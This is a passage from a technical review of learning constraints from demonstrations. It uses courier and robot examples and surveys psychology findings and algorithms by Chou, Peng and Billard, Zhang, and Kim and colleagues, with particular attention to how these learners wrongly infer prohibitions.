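Children also turn regularities into rules when nobody is teaching them. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, introduced children and adults to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless habits such as which berries they ate. The researchers then described individuals who departed from their group's habit, such as a Hibble who ate berries more typical of a Glerk. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad to behave differently from one's own group. This tendency declined with age, and adults did not share the children's judgment. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* extended the work to mainland China.

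This suggests that children, at least, move easily from "they never do that" to "they mustn't do that", but it gives no reason to think the step is sound. Nothing the children knew about the Hibbles suggested a rule about berries. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, which reports studies of 747 children and adults, found that children also said it was wrong for an invented animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind, where social rules could hardly be involved. The judgement may therefore come from how children think about categories. Roberts and colleagues also gave participants a second group to compare with the first, whereas a set of courier recordings shows only couriers.

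The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several groups of colleagues have studied a closer question, which is what people assume about an action that no stated rule mentions. People may assume *natural liberty*, that anything not forbidden is permitted, or *residual prohibition*, that anything not permitted is forbidden. In the experiments in Gaus and Nichols's *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, people tended to infer natural liberty after learning prohibitions and residual prohibition after learning permissions. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) predicted this pattern from the idea that teachers choose informative examples, and found it across several experiments.

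Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where an older mouse taught the others a rule book containing only two rules. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns. The others read that mice must not visit those barns. Everyone then rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn, from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions, although none of the rules mentioned the green barn.

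A demonstration resembles a permission because it shows something that is allowed without directly showing what isn't. A learner that sees only demonstrations is therefore in much the same position as the people who read about the permitted barns and concluded that the green barn was off limits. But they had good grounds for that conclusion, because they had read that the book had only two rules, and a third ought to have been there if visits to the green barn were allowed. Nobody claims that a courier log lists everything that is allowed. The participants were also reading rules in words, so the experiment doesn't measure what people infer from watching behaviour.

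Stegall and colleagues gave another 40 adults a version in which mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. The average rating of whether mice were permitted to visit the green barn was 4.02, not reliably different from the midpoint of 3.5. The average rating of whether the visit was forbidden was 2.68, reliably below the midpoint. So obligations, unlike permissions, did not lead people to conclude that the green barn was forbidden. This may be the better comparison for errands, since a delivery list specifies where couriers have to go but not where else they may go.

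*Unspoken Rules* also found that participants who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended towards natural liberty, though less so if the unmentioned action might cause harm. People therefore don't seem to apply one fixed default to every unmentioned action. They also don't always share the same default. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) tested 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, and found that children who had learned prohibitions remained restrictive about new actions until the age of five.

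### Questions for whoever collected the data

An engineer who has only the recordings cannot tell which kind of sampling produced them, but the person who collected them often can. The engineer can start by asking who decided where the demonstrators went. If they chose freely among all the places open to them, each visit elsewhere is some evidence that an unvisited room is off limits. If they followed a parcel list, the room may be unvisited because of the list, and the engineer should ask to see it. Nobody had a reason to visit a room that was never on the list, so its absence from the recordings is no evidence of a rule.

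Many collections mix free choices with errands. Suppose each of the ten visits in the room example had an even chance of being a free choice among permitted rooms, and otherwise came from an errand equally likely to lead to any of the ten rooms. If the log includes refused errands, each visit favours the narrow rule by 1.5 to 1, and all ten together favour it by about 58 to 1. This is much weaker evidence than the 1,024 to 1 from ten free choices, but still substantial.

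The collector should also report what happened to errands that nobody completed. A note that a guard turned a courier away from the server room is much better evidence of a prohibition than any number of rounds that happened not to go there. If the system deletes such attempts, the completed rounds sample only permitted places, so a place's absence is stronger evidence of a prohibition wherever errands would normally have led. The absence is weak evidence if couriers never attempted the errand.

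It also matters which recordings were kept. Suppose one round in five normally passes through a basement archive, but the detour is so slow that only one in fifty of the quickest rounds does. Thirty ordinary rounds would all miss the archive about once in 800 times. Thirty rounds from a collection of the quickest would all miss it about 55 percent of the time, so its absence from them would be weak evidence of a rule against entering it. If the collector discarded rounds only for being slow and still has them, one visit to the archive among them would show that it is permitted. If the collector instead discarded rounds for breaking an access rule, the absence is more informative, provided that the deletions removed only the violations and not whole rounds that also included permitted visits.

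If someone made the demonstrations to teach, the engineer needs to know whether that person knew the whole building, meant to show everything permitted and had time to finish. If all three are true, an omission is strong evidence of a prohibition. If a supervisor knew only the west wing, or ran out of time on the third floor, her demonstrations provide almost no evidence about the places she didn't reach. The engineer also needs to know who the demonstrations were made for. A training video for new human couriers may leave out the canteen because any employee would assume it was open to them, and a robot that learns from the video would be wrong to treat the omission as a prohibition.

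Instructions to demonstrators can also keep places out of the recordings. Suppose the person running the cameras asked couriers to stay in the main corridors during the recording session so that the tracking would work. That temporary request fully explains why the side corridors never appear. Limited camera coverage can likewise fully explain why other places are missing, and couriers may have gone to those places every day.

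Finally, the engineer should ask how many separate choices the recordings contain. If the ten visits in the room example consist of five free choices and a repeat of the same five, they favour the narrow rule by 2^5, or 32 to 1, because the repeats add no evidence. Sixty rounds by one courier on a fixed route may reflect a single decision by whoever drew up the route.

Sometimes nobody remembers how the demonstrations were chosen, or the data came from another company without records. The engineer can then calculate the result for each plausible way they were chosen. If a room appears forbidden under strong sampling but open under weak sampling, the engineer cannot tell from the recordings alone whether it is forbidden, no matter how many there are.

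## Testing whether demonstrators would have gone there

Even when couriers choose their own routes, they skip open rooms that they have no reason to enter. Their absence from a room is evidence of a rule only if going there would have served them better than what they did. The learner therefore has to compare each recorded path with a *counterfactual trajectory*, a path the demonstrator could have taken and would have preferred if no unknown constraint existed. For example, a rule would explain why every courier walks around the server room when a shortcut runs through it. But if the east corridor isn't on any shortcut, the fact that couriers never use it isn't evidence of a rule.

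Scobee and Sastry's touch probability applies a looser version of this test, because it gives some weight to every path, even bad ones. In the three-route example, that was enough for pure maximum likelihood to forbid the car park, which had twice the cost of the hallway. A stricter test counts only paths with a lower cost than the demonstrated one. It would flag the server room as possibly forbidden, because its cost is 2 and the hallway's is 3, but it would not flag the car park, however many couriers stayed out of it.

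### Finding cheaper paths

Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on the stricter test. In their method, the demonstrator minimises a known quantity, such as distance, and obeys both the known constraints (how the system can move, and where it starts and ends) and an unknown one. If the demonstrator took the best permitted path, then any path that scores lower on that quantity and satisfies the known constraints must break the unknown one.

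The learner finds such paths by *hit-and-run sampling*. It starts from one cheaper path, picks a random direction in which to alter it, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of cheaper paths, and repeats. In the long run, this spreads the samples evenly over the set. The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. It looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

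- the sum of O(z) over the cells on each demonstration is 0
- the sum of O(z) over the cells on each cheaper path is at least 1.

A long lower-cost path reveals little about which cells are forbidden. If it crosses ten unvisited cells, the second condition rules out only one of the 1,024 ways to label them, the one in which all ten are permitted. Chou and colleagues therefore alter a short piece of a demonstration at a time. If the altered path has a lower cost and differs from the demonstration in just one cell, that cell must be forbidden.

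On the 25-cell grid, one demonstration left 262,144 possible sets of forbidden cells, and adding the better-scoring paths cut this to 11,648. With two demonstrations, adding those paths cut the number from 4,096 to 48. The three sets that remain after all four demonstrations differ only in two cells. Every better-scoring path that passes through one of these cells also passes through the other, so the first, the second or both could be forbidden.

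A program that returns an arbitrary consistent set might therefore forbid a permitted cell. To avoid this, Chou and colleagues require each cell in turn to be permitted and check whether any consistent set remains. If none does, the cell is certainly forbidden. This test doesn't show that either of the two doubtful cells is forbidden.

### Which forbidden states the learner can identify

The learner can identify a forbidden state with certainty only if the state is within one time step of the forbidden region's edge. When demonstrators avoid a better path, the learner can attribute this to one state only if all the others on the path are known to be permitted, including those just before and after it. Every path through a state deep inside the region also passes through forbidden neighbours, which could explain why demonstrators avoided the path. For continuous movement, where the time steps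 shrink to zero, the learner can be certain only about the boundary itself.

Often the learner can identify even less. When demonstrators minimize distance, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative, so the learner cannot infer from it whether the places beside it are prohibited. Chou and colleagues could not establish that the parts of an obstacle next to its long straight edges were prohibited, because no shorter path passed through only one state there. The learner also has few alternative paths to sample when a vehicle can barely steer.

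An unvisited state that is not on any path better than the demonstrated ones appears in neither of the two conditions, so its value can be 0 or 1 without affecting anything else. The demonstrations therefore don't show whether it is forbidden. The east corridor is in this position, and only a further assumption can settle its status. In some experiments, Chou and colleagues added a preference for solutions in which neighbouring cells have the same status. This improved the results, but the status assigned to a cell is no longer guaranteed to be certain, and the method could classify an ordinary corridor as forbidden because the room next to it is off limits.

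*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) instead assumes that the forbidden region has a particular kind of shape. On the grid, only a visit can prove that a cell is permitted. If the region is assumed to be a single rectangle, the learner can also conclude that an unvisited cell is permitted when no rectangle containing it would fit the data. If the assumed shape is wrong, that conclusion may be wrong too.

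The program can infer false prohibitions even when the cost is correct. A lower-cost path may cross the forbidden region between two sampled moments. If all but one of its sampled points lie in cells known to be permitted, the program infers that the remaining point's cell is forbidden, though it may be permitted too. In the 2018 experiments with a simulated car, Chou and colleagues saw a cluster of wrongly forbidden cells beside the obstacle. The lower-cost paths had entered those cells and offset the added cost by cutting through the obstacle. Sampling the paths at shorter intervals prevents the error, and a later demonstration through one of those cells corrects it.

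People also don't always choose the best route. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best route, the learner can count a path as evidence only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. When δ is 10 percent, the hallway's cost of 3 gives a limit of 2.73, so the server room route, which costs 2, still counts. When δ is 50 percent, the limit is exactly 2, so the route no longer counts. For recordings of people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths below 90 percent of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe and reduced the probability that a path was unsafe to zero as its cost rose to the driver's own. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

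A modest allowance is too small to account for a strong habit. If couriers still avoid the west stairwell out of habit months after its repair, they are passing up a real shortcut, and the test will wrongly classify the stairwell as forbidden.

### Treating better paths as unlabelled

When demonstrators don't take a better path, we can infer only that something on it is forbidden. The couriers' shortcut through the server room also includes stretches of ordinary hallway, and a classifier that learns to separate shortcuts from demonstrations may label those as forbidden too. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, label only the demonstrated states as permitted and treat the states on high-reward trajectories as unlabelled, so each of those could be permitted or forbidden.

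Their method alternates between training a policy to earn a high reward under the current constraints and using that policy's trajectories to update the constraints. A filter keeps only trajectories whose reward is at least 1 + α times that of a demonstration from the same starting point. α is 0.05 in two tasks and 0 in a third. Without the filter, a badly trained policy might wander through permitted states for no good reason, and the network would learn to forbid them.

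The network estimates the probability that a state in the training data came from a demonstration. To turn this into the probability that the state is permitted, Peng and Billard assume that every permitted state has the same chance f of carrying a label. Then

P(permitted | s) = P(labelled | s) / f,

and a state is more likely permitted than not if P(labelled | s) is above 0.5f. An ordinary classifier would put the threshold at 0.5. Suppose the demonstrations contain one visit to a hallway for every three by the learner's policy, so that P(labelled | s) is 0.25. The ordinary classifier forbids the hallway, but with f at 0.4 the threshold drops to 0.2 and the hallway stays open.

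The assumption implies that, outside the forbidden areas, the experts and the learner's policy go to the same places about equally often. It fails for a permitted place that no expert visited, because that place's chance of being labeled is zero instead of f. Lowering the threshold doesn't help when a state's estimate is close to zero. If the policy crosses the east corridor on the way to a forbidden shortcut, the method will probably forbid the corridor too.

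Peng and Billard tested three simulated tasks: a point robot circling between two walls, another circling an irregular obstacle, and the Ant robot with a wall behind it. They measured *intersection over union* (IoU), the area both marked as forbidden and truly forbidden, divided by the area that is either. Their method had a higher IoU and fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method on the first two tasks, and the two methods were close on the third. On the obstacle task, with only six demonstrations, parts of the learned constraint stayed wrong. They attribute this to the number and coverage of the demonstrations, and regard it as a fundamental difficulty of learning constraints without prior knowledge.

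IoU combines false and missed prohibitions into one score. If ten cells are forbidden, a learner that marks those ten and ten permitted ones scores 0.5, and so does a learner that marks only five of the ten.

Rewards can also be misleading. Peng and Billard re-ran Anwar and colleagues' code on a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the likelihood method had produced higher rewards than a plain classifier. The two learned constraints had the same IoU. The robot trained with the classifier got lower rewards because the classifier output 0.5 wherever experts and policy overlapped, and the training procedure treated this as a constant penalty. When Peng and Billard counted only outputs below 0.2 as forbidden, the reward gap closed. Anwar and colleagues' transfer experiments used different robots, but the finding weakens the case for reading low rewards there as a sign of excessive prohibitions.

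A follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, first selects the unlabelled states that are most reliably forbidden, then trains an ordinary classifier on these states and the demonstrations.

### Generating alternatives from a learned model

Peng and Billard's method needs a simulator in which the policy can try things out. Counterfactual KKT, by Zhang and colleagues, needs only the demonstrations and the reward. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the state, and uses that network to generate alternatives.

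The method takes its name from the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, equations that normally hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. The idea is that if a small change to a step would have earned more and the demonstrator didn't make it, something must have stood in the way. In the notation of the first section, the conditions at each step are

c(x, u) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ · c(x, u) = 0,

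and the gradient of −r + λc, plus a term for the learned dynamics, must be zero. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the demonstrator back, and it can be positive only where the demonstrator is right at the limit. Zhang and colleagues penalise departures from these conditions one step at a time. The exact conditions link neighbouring steps, but training on them proved unstable.

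These conditions apply only to demonstrated states. To learn about other states, the method starts from a demonstrated one, generates 64 random variations of the next 24 actions, and predicts where each leads. It adds an estimate of later reward so that a quick gain that ends in a bad position doesn't count as an improvement. Variations that do better than the expert's own actions become synthetic evidence, and training raises the average constraint value along each one.

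Zhang and colleagues prove that a better variant must enter a forbidden state at least once, provided that the expert was optimal and the dynamics and future rewards are exact. If the variant were permitted throughout, the expert could have followed it and earned more. Since the model is only approximate, they also checked the selected variants against the true rules in five robot tasks, and found that between 92 and 100 percent contained a forbidden state.

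Training on an average penalises the permitted states in a variant along with the forbidden ones. For a hopping robot, about a quarter of the states in the selected variants were permitted. Only 8 percent of the first states in its variants broke the rule, compared with 72 percent of the last, so the wrongly penalised states were mostly close to what the expert had done.

### What the comparison with other methods measures

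Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Counterfactual KKT, with three others that learn from fixed recordings. All three also received data that could include violations. In four simulated mazes, Counterfactual KKT had an average IoU of 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main competing method, and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method adapted to produce constraints. In the five robot tasks, robots trained with its constraints committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. Their reward was higher on two tasks and lower on three.

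None of these figures measures false prohibitions alone. Violations reflect only missed constraints, and IoU combines those with false prohibitions. For the maze scores, Zhang and colleagues also marked the 15 percent of positions with the highest constraint values as forbidden for every method. That tests how well each method ranks positions, but doesn't show how many it would forbid at its own threshold.

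A test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. In recordings containing both permitted and forbidden behaviour, they compared the share of steps that was truly permitted with the share that the learned constraint admitted. These shares give a minimum for the false positive rate, which is the fraction of permitted steps that the constraint rejected. For the hopping robot, 45.3 percent of steps were permitted and the constraint admitted 24.1 percent. Even if every admitted step was permitted, the constraint rejected 21.2 of the 45.3 points, or 47 percent of the permitted steps. The last column below gives this minimum for each task, calculated here because Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

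| Task | Truly permitted | Admitted, synthetic variants only | Admitted, KKT conditions only | Admitted, full method | Permitted steps rejected, at least |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, speed limit | 77.4% | 0% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 12% |
| Ant, joint limits | 63.2% | 0% | 89.0% | 52.8% | 16% |
| Hopping robot | 45.3% | 0% | 58.6% | 24.1% | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 51.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 30% |
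| Walking robot | 25.9% | 0% | 69.2% | 20.3% | 22% |

The full method was too restrictive on all five tasks. With the synthetic variants alone, the learned constraint rejected everything, and two of the robots committed no violations because they achieved almost nothing. With the KKT conditions alone, the constraint was usually too permissive. The variants helped rank states from safe to unsafe, but the method needed the demonstrated steps to place the boundary.

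It is easier to see whether a learned constraint forbids too much or too little when it has only one unknown number. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the learner the form of the rule, "do not go further back than θ", where the true θ was −3. For HalfCheetah, their method estimated −2.98, while ICSDICE estimated −1.23, which falsely forbids a strip almost 1.8 units wide. For Ant, their method estimated −2.05, which falsely forbids nearly one unit, while ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which allows about one unit that should be forbidden.

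### When the assumed reward is wrong

Whether a path counts as better depends on the reward the learner assumes. If that reward leaves out something people care about, such as the wait for the goods lift, the learner may wrongly infer that the lift is forbidden when people just dislike waiting for it.

Suppose the car park in the three-route example is muddy, so that crossing it really costs a courier 12, while the learner still assumes 6. No rule forbids it. With the server room already ruled out, the learner expects nearly 5 percent of couriers to cross the car park, but the true figure is about one in 8,000. After 100 demonstrations without a crossing, the learner computes the odds in favour of a prohibition as

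(1 + e⁻³)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 129 to 1.

With the correct cost, the ratio is (1 + e⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.01 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

More data makes the mistake worse, because the mud keeps couriers away every day and the learner counts each day as support for a rule. After 200 demonstrations, the learner's ratio is about 16,600 to 1, while the correct one is still only 1.02 to 1.

Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 would still leave the car park open, since the gain per demonstration doesn't grow with more data. But if the learner assumed a cost of 5 for the car park, the gain would rise from 0.049 to 0.127 and the learner would accept the prohibition. The stricter test of Chou and colleagues doesn't rule out the car park as long as its assumed cost is above the hallway's 3. But if the learner assumed 2.5, a single demonstration would be enough to classify the car park as certainly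 forbidden, and the test gives no odds that would show doubt.

Another option is to learn penalties instead of absolute prohibitions. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) attaches a numerical penalty to each constraint, so the mud could carry an extra penalty of 6, and a robot could still cross it if the hallway were blocked. But the demonstrations alone would not reveal the size of the penalty. The ratio between a total ban and the correct penalty is also 1.01 to 1, so 100 demonstrations fit both almost equally well.

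### Checking the reward

An engineer can start by repeating the calculation with other plausible costs. For 100 demonstrations that all use the hallway, the odds in favour of forbidding the car park are:

| Assumed cost of the car park | Odds in favour of a prohibition |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | about 325,000 to 1 |
| 6 | 129 to 1 |
| 7 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 12 | 1.01 to 1 |

Raising the assumed cost of crossing the car park from 6 to 8 removes nearly all the evidence. If we don't know which value is right, nobody should be persuaded by the 129 to 1 figure.

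A better remedy is to estimate the reward where no unknown rule applies, as Scobee and Sastry did by recording people on an empty floor before adding the obstacle. The courier company might have recordings from before it introduced any access rules. With all three routes open, an assumed cost of 6 implies that 1.3 percent of trips would cross the car park. About 225 trips without a crossing would make that assumption doubtful at the usual 5 percent level. Because no rule was in force, the learner would have to raise the estimated cost instead of adding a prohibition.

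This works only if conditions match. If the earlier recordings come from a dry summer, they will support a cost of 6 that is wrong in winter. There is also a limit to what we can learn from any such period. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour determines a reward only up to two kinds of change. One adds the same expected total to every course of action from a given start, so it does not affect which route is best. The other changes the reward in states that the demonstrator never reaches, which may be the states in doubt.

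Estimating the reward introduces further errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations in HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. The KKT conditions depend on how the reward changes with small changes in state and action, and a network can predict the values well but get these slopes wrong. Training the network on the true slopes as well reduced violations to 51, but an engineer who doesn't know the reward won't have those slopes. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much permitted behaviour the resulting constraints rejected.

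Contradictions in the data can also expose a wrong reward. Suppose the assumed reward ranks one path above the couriers' usual one, and other recordings show couriers visiting every place along it. No forbidden place can explain why they didn't take it, so either the reward is wrong or the couriers chose badly. The method of Chou and colleagues has no solution in this case, because it requires every visited place to be allowed and every higher-ranked path to include a forbidden one. Their 2019 paper handles this by finding a constraint that rules out as many of the higher-ranked paths as possible. An engineer should look at the remaining paths before discarding them, since a large number suggests that the reward is missing something. The check covers only places that appear in the recordings, so it would not reveal mud in a car park that nobody crossed.

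Some methods account for uncertainty about the reward when learning constraints. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) addresses the case where both the cost function and the constraint are uncertain. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not require a known reward. It uses demonstrators who pursue different goals under the same constraints.

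## Using varied tasks and demonstrators

Couriers, cleaners and technicians in the same building follow the same access rules but move around it for different reasons. No courier had a parcel for the east corridor that month, but a cleaner mopped it every evening. If the company adds one cleaning shift to its sixty courier rounds, the data will include a rule-abiding person in the corridor, and a learner that never forbids a visited state will leave it open. Adding another thousand courier rounds from the same month would not have that effect.

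One visit to a state by someone who obeys the rules shows that the state is permitted, while even many absences from it may mean little. People with other goals are therefore the most useful demonstrators to add, because they pass through states that the existing demonstrators had no reason to enter. In 2018, Chou and colleagues presented learning a constraint shared across tasks as a new problem. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues developed a method for this problem that works with neural networks, and explained why data from a single task tend to produce false prohibitions.

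### Constraint learning as a game

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two parts of a training program. The *policy player* searches for the policy with the highest reward under the current constraint. The *constraint player* then searches for the constraint that penalises the learner's policies most heavily relative to the expert's. The two alternate, so when the policy player finds a high-reward route that the expert didn't use, the constraint player can widen the gap in penalties by forbidding it.

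In a simplified version, c(s) is 1 if the constraint forbids state s and 0 if it permits it. J(π, c) is then the average number of forbidden states that policy π visits on one path. At each turn the constraint player maximises

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

where π_E is the expert's policy. The program averages this difference over all the learner's policies so far and subtracts a term that keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly. Forbidding one more state adds the learner's average number of visits to it, minus the expert's.

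In the three-route example, a learner with no prohibitions goes through the server room on 72.1 percent of trips, along the hallway on 26.5 percent and through the car park on 1.3 percent. The couriers always take the hallway. The constraint player therefore gains 0.721 by forbidding the server room and 0.013 by forbidding the car park, but would lose 0.735 by forbidding the hallway. It does best by forbidding both the server room and the car park.

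Forbidding the car park yields a small gain only because the learner spreads its trips over all three routes. If it always took the best open route, it would use the server room until that was forbidden and then the hallway, so forbidding the car park would gain nothing. But programmers commonly reward a policy for *entropy*, or keeping its choices varied, which helps it explore. Kim and colleagues point out that such a policy has some chance of reaching every reachable state, provided nothing else limits the form it can take. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every reachable state that the expert never visited, which is the trivial solution again.

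Kim and colleagues' guarantee for a single task doesn't exclude this outcome. It says that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints found along the way leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule hardly more often. A constraint that forbids everything except the hallway leads to such a policy. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose between constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

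A single task can be enough if the engineer already knows the form of the rule. Kim and colleagues ran two tests with the Ant robot in which the learned constraint could only be a speed limit or a straight boundary with an unknown slope. After ten turns, their method's estimates were both within 0.006 of the true values, 0.75 for the speed and 0.5 for the slope. An adaptation of the method of Chou and colleagues was off by 0.25 and 0.31. Kim and colleagues had replaced that method's way of sampling paths, which was impractical for tasks this long, with a search over policies. Their own method no longer recovered the exact constraint when they added noise to the expert's actions. The access rules of an office building don't reduce to one unknown number, so an engineer there needs other ways to limit false prohibitions.

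### One constraint for several tasks

In the multi-task version, each task has its own known reward and its own policy player, but all the tasks share one constraint player. This player adds up the differences between learner and expert over all the tasks and chooses a single constraint. The method assumes that all the demonstrators follow the same rules and can move in the same ways.

The algorithm starts by discarding every candidate constraint that any expert violates. This step is needed because adding up the differences isn't enough to clear a state. Suppose technicians cross the car park on every round to check its drains. The learner's policy for their task will cross it too, so that task contributes a difference of about zero, and the total is still about 0.013 in favour of forbidding the car park. The first step does clear it, because a single crossing by a technician removes all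 the constraints that forbid it.

The protection is weaker in the neural-network version. Kim and colleagues train the network towards 1 on states from the learner's paths and towards −1 on states from the experts' paths. If the learner contributes l visits to a state and the experts contribute e, the output that fits best is

(l − e) / (l + e).

With the couriers' data alone, e is zero for the car park, so the best output is 1, however rarely the learner goes there. Adding the technicians' data lowers the best output to about 0.006. In their maze experiment, Kim and colleagues counted a cell as forbidden if the average output was above 0.5. By this formula, a state counts as allowed if experts make up at least a quarter of the visits to it, so one expert visit among a hundred by the learner would not be enough. The one-quarter figure is only a rough guide, because what a network learns about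 one state also affects its output for neighbouring states.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine a constraint exactly, but only under demanding conditions. They describe each expert by how often it takes each action in each state. On a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, this takes 400 numbers, so each expert is a point in a 400-dimensional space. A flat boundary in that space separates safe policies from unsafe ones. Just as three points that aren't in a line determine a plane in ordinary space, 400 sufficiently different experts would determine this boundary. Each expert must also get as much reward as the constraint allows and be able to get more by violating it, since an expert that the constraint doesn't limit isn't on the boundary.

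The result doesn't cover absolute prohibitions, because another condition requires each expert to take every reachable action at least occasionally. A courier who never enters the server room doesn't meet that condition. The result suits rules that limit an average, where an expert can exceed the limit at one point if it makes up for it elsewhere. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal for realistic problems.

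Their weaker guarantee treats the demonstrated tasks as a random sample of the tasks that the robot will face. With enough tasks, a robot that obeys the learned constraint will, on average over new tasks, earn nearly as much as the experts and break the true rule little more than they do. The proof also limits a kind of false prohibition that matters in use, one that outlaws what an expert would do on a new task. If the learner chooses among F possible constraints after seeing K tasks, the chance that the chosen constraint outlaws the expert's behaviour in more than a share ε of new tasks is at most

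2F × exp(−2Kε²).

Suppose an engineer wants 95 percent confidence that this happens in no more than one new task in ten. By this formula, about 530 tasks are enough if the learner chooses from a library of 1,000 constraints. If the learner may forbid any set of cells on a 100-cell grid, it needs about 3,650. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer tasks may work in practice, but they show how much it helps to limit the learner to a short list of plausible rules.

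Because the guarantee is an average, it allows complete failure on rare tasks. If one delivery in fifty goes to the east corridor, a constraint that blocks all of those deliveries still meets the one-in-ten limit. If tenants move into the corridor after the recording ends, the new deliveries no longer come from the same mix of tasks, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Ten goals in one maze

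Kim and colleagues tested the multi-task method in a simulated 10-by-10 maze with 36 wall cells and 64 free cells. The experts started at the top left or bottom left and travelled to one of the ten cells in the right-hand column. The learner could pass through walls and incurred only a penalty that it never observed, so it had to infer the walls' locations from the experts' routes.

They compared four ways of using the demonstrations. One used a single goal. Two others trained a separate network for each of the ten goals and then took either the average or the maximum of the ten outputs. The last trained one network on the data from all ten goals. Counting cells in the published grids gives these results:

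| Training | Free cells marked as wall, out of 64 | Goal cells blocked, out of 10 | False discovery rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One goal | 15 | 7 | 29% |
| Ten networks, average | 16 | 6 | 31% |
| Ten networks, maximum | 33 | 10 | 48% |
| One network, all ten goals | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All four versions marked every real wall, so they differ only in their false prohibitions. The network trained on one goal would have kept a robot from reaching seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten such networks hardly helped, and taking the maximum more than doubled the number of false walls. One of those extra walls closed the only gap between the left and right sides of the maze, although every expert had to go through it. The experts may have crossed only a small part of that cell, leaving unvisited most of the points that Kim and colleagues sampled there.

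Joint training did better because it trained one network on all ten goals, while the average and the maximum combined networks trained on one goal each. The number of demonstrations doesn't explain the difference, since those networks also covered all ten goals between them. A network trained only on trips to the top right corner has no data from the experts who went to the bottom right, so it may mark their cells as wall. When the program averages the outputs, nine networks trained without a visit to a cell can outweigh the one trained with a visit, even though a single visit is better evidence than nine absences. Taking the maximum is worse, because a cell counts as wall if any one network marks it. In joint training, a visit to a cell on any task counts against marking it as wall during training, before the network has learned a prohibition.

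Kim and colleagues did not test the minimum, which would mark a cell as wall only if all ten networks did. A single network that had learned from a visit to a cell could then correct the other nine if they had wrongly marked it as wall. But the minimum would also miss more real walls, because one network's error would be enough to leave a wall cell unmarked. If each network had an independent 5 percent chance of missing a particular wall cell, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one missed it.

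This is strong evidence for combining the data before training, but it comes from one maze with simulated experts whose rewards the learner knew. The ten tasks also covered every possible goal, so the experiment doesn't show how the joint network would have treated a new destination in a part of the maze no expert had entered.

More tasks also help less if the method permits only behaviour drawn from the demonstrations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* lets the learner use mixtures of the demonstrated policies and treats other behaviour as unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to replaying what experts did may perform very badly on a new task.

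### Demonstrators with different preferences

Recordings of people at work often don't show what each person was trying to achieve. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, takes unlabelled trajectories from a mix of experts. The engineer specifies how many kinds of expert there are and which features of the terrain they may care about, and the algorithm estimates how much each kind values each feature.

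It does this in rounds. It calculates the probability that each kind of expert produced each trajectory, then adjusts each kind's preferences to fit the trajectories that kind probably produced. It then adds constraints that apply to everyone, using the greedy step and stopping threshold described earlier. Only unvisited states can become constraints, so in the paper's test with grass lovers and rock lovers, a single walk across some rocks kept those tiles off the list of constraints.

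Even so, the algorithm forbade some ordinary tiles that neither kind had visited. Its false positive rate averaged about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points over the 50 simulated runs, so some runs were considerably worse. On a grid of 36 tiles, 2 percent is less than one false prohibition per run on average. The run that Shah and colleagues illustrated had several, so it was either worse than average or used different settings.

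Shah and colleagues also ran the algorithm on the same mixed data while telling it to assume only one kind of expert:

| Measure | One kind assumed | Two kinds assumed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision (share of marked states truly forbidden) | 0.857 | 0.869 |
| Share of forbidden states found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Separating the two kinds of demonstrator improved every measure, but by much less than the results varied between runs. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of having varied demonstrators, because both versions of the algorithm received the same mixed trajectories. To measure that, one could compare the number of false prohibitions the algorithm learns from 20 grass lovers' trajectories with the number it learns from ten trajectories of each kind.

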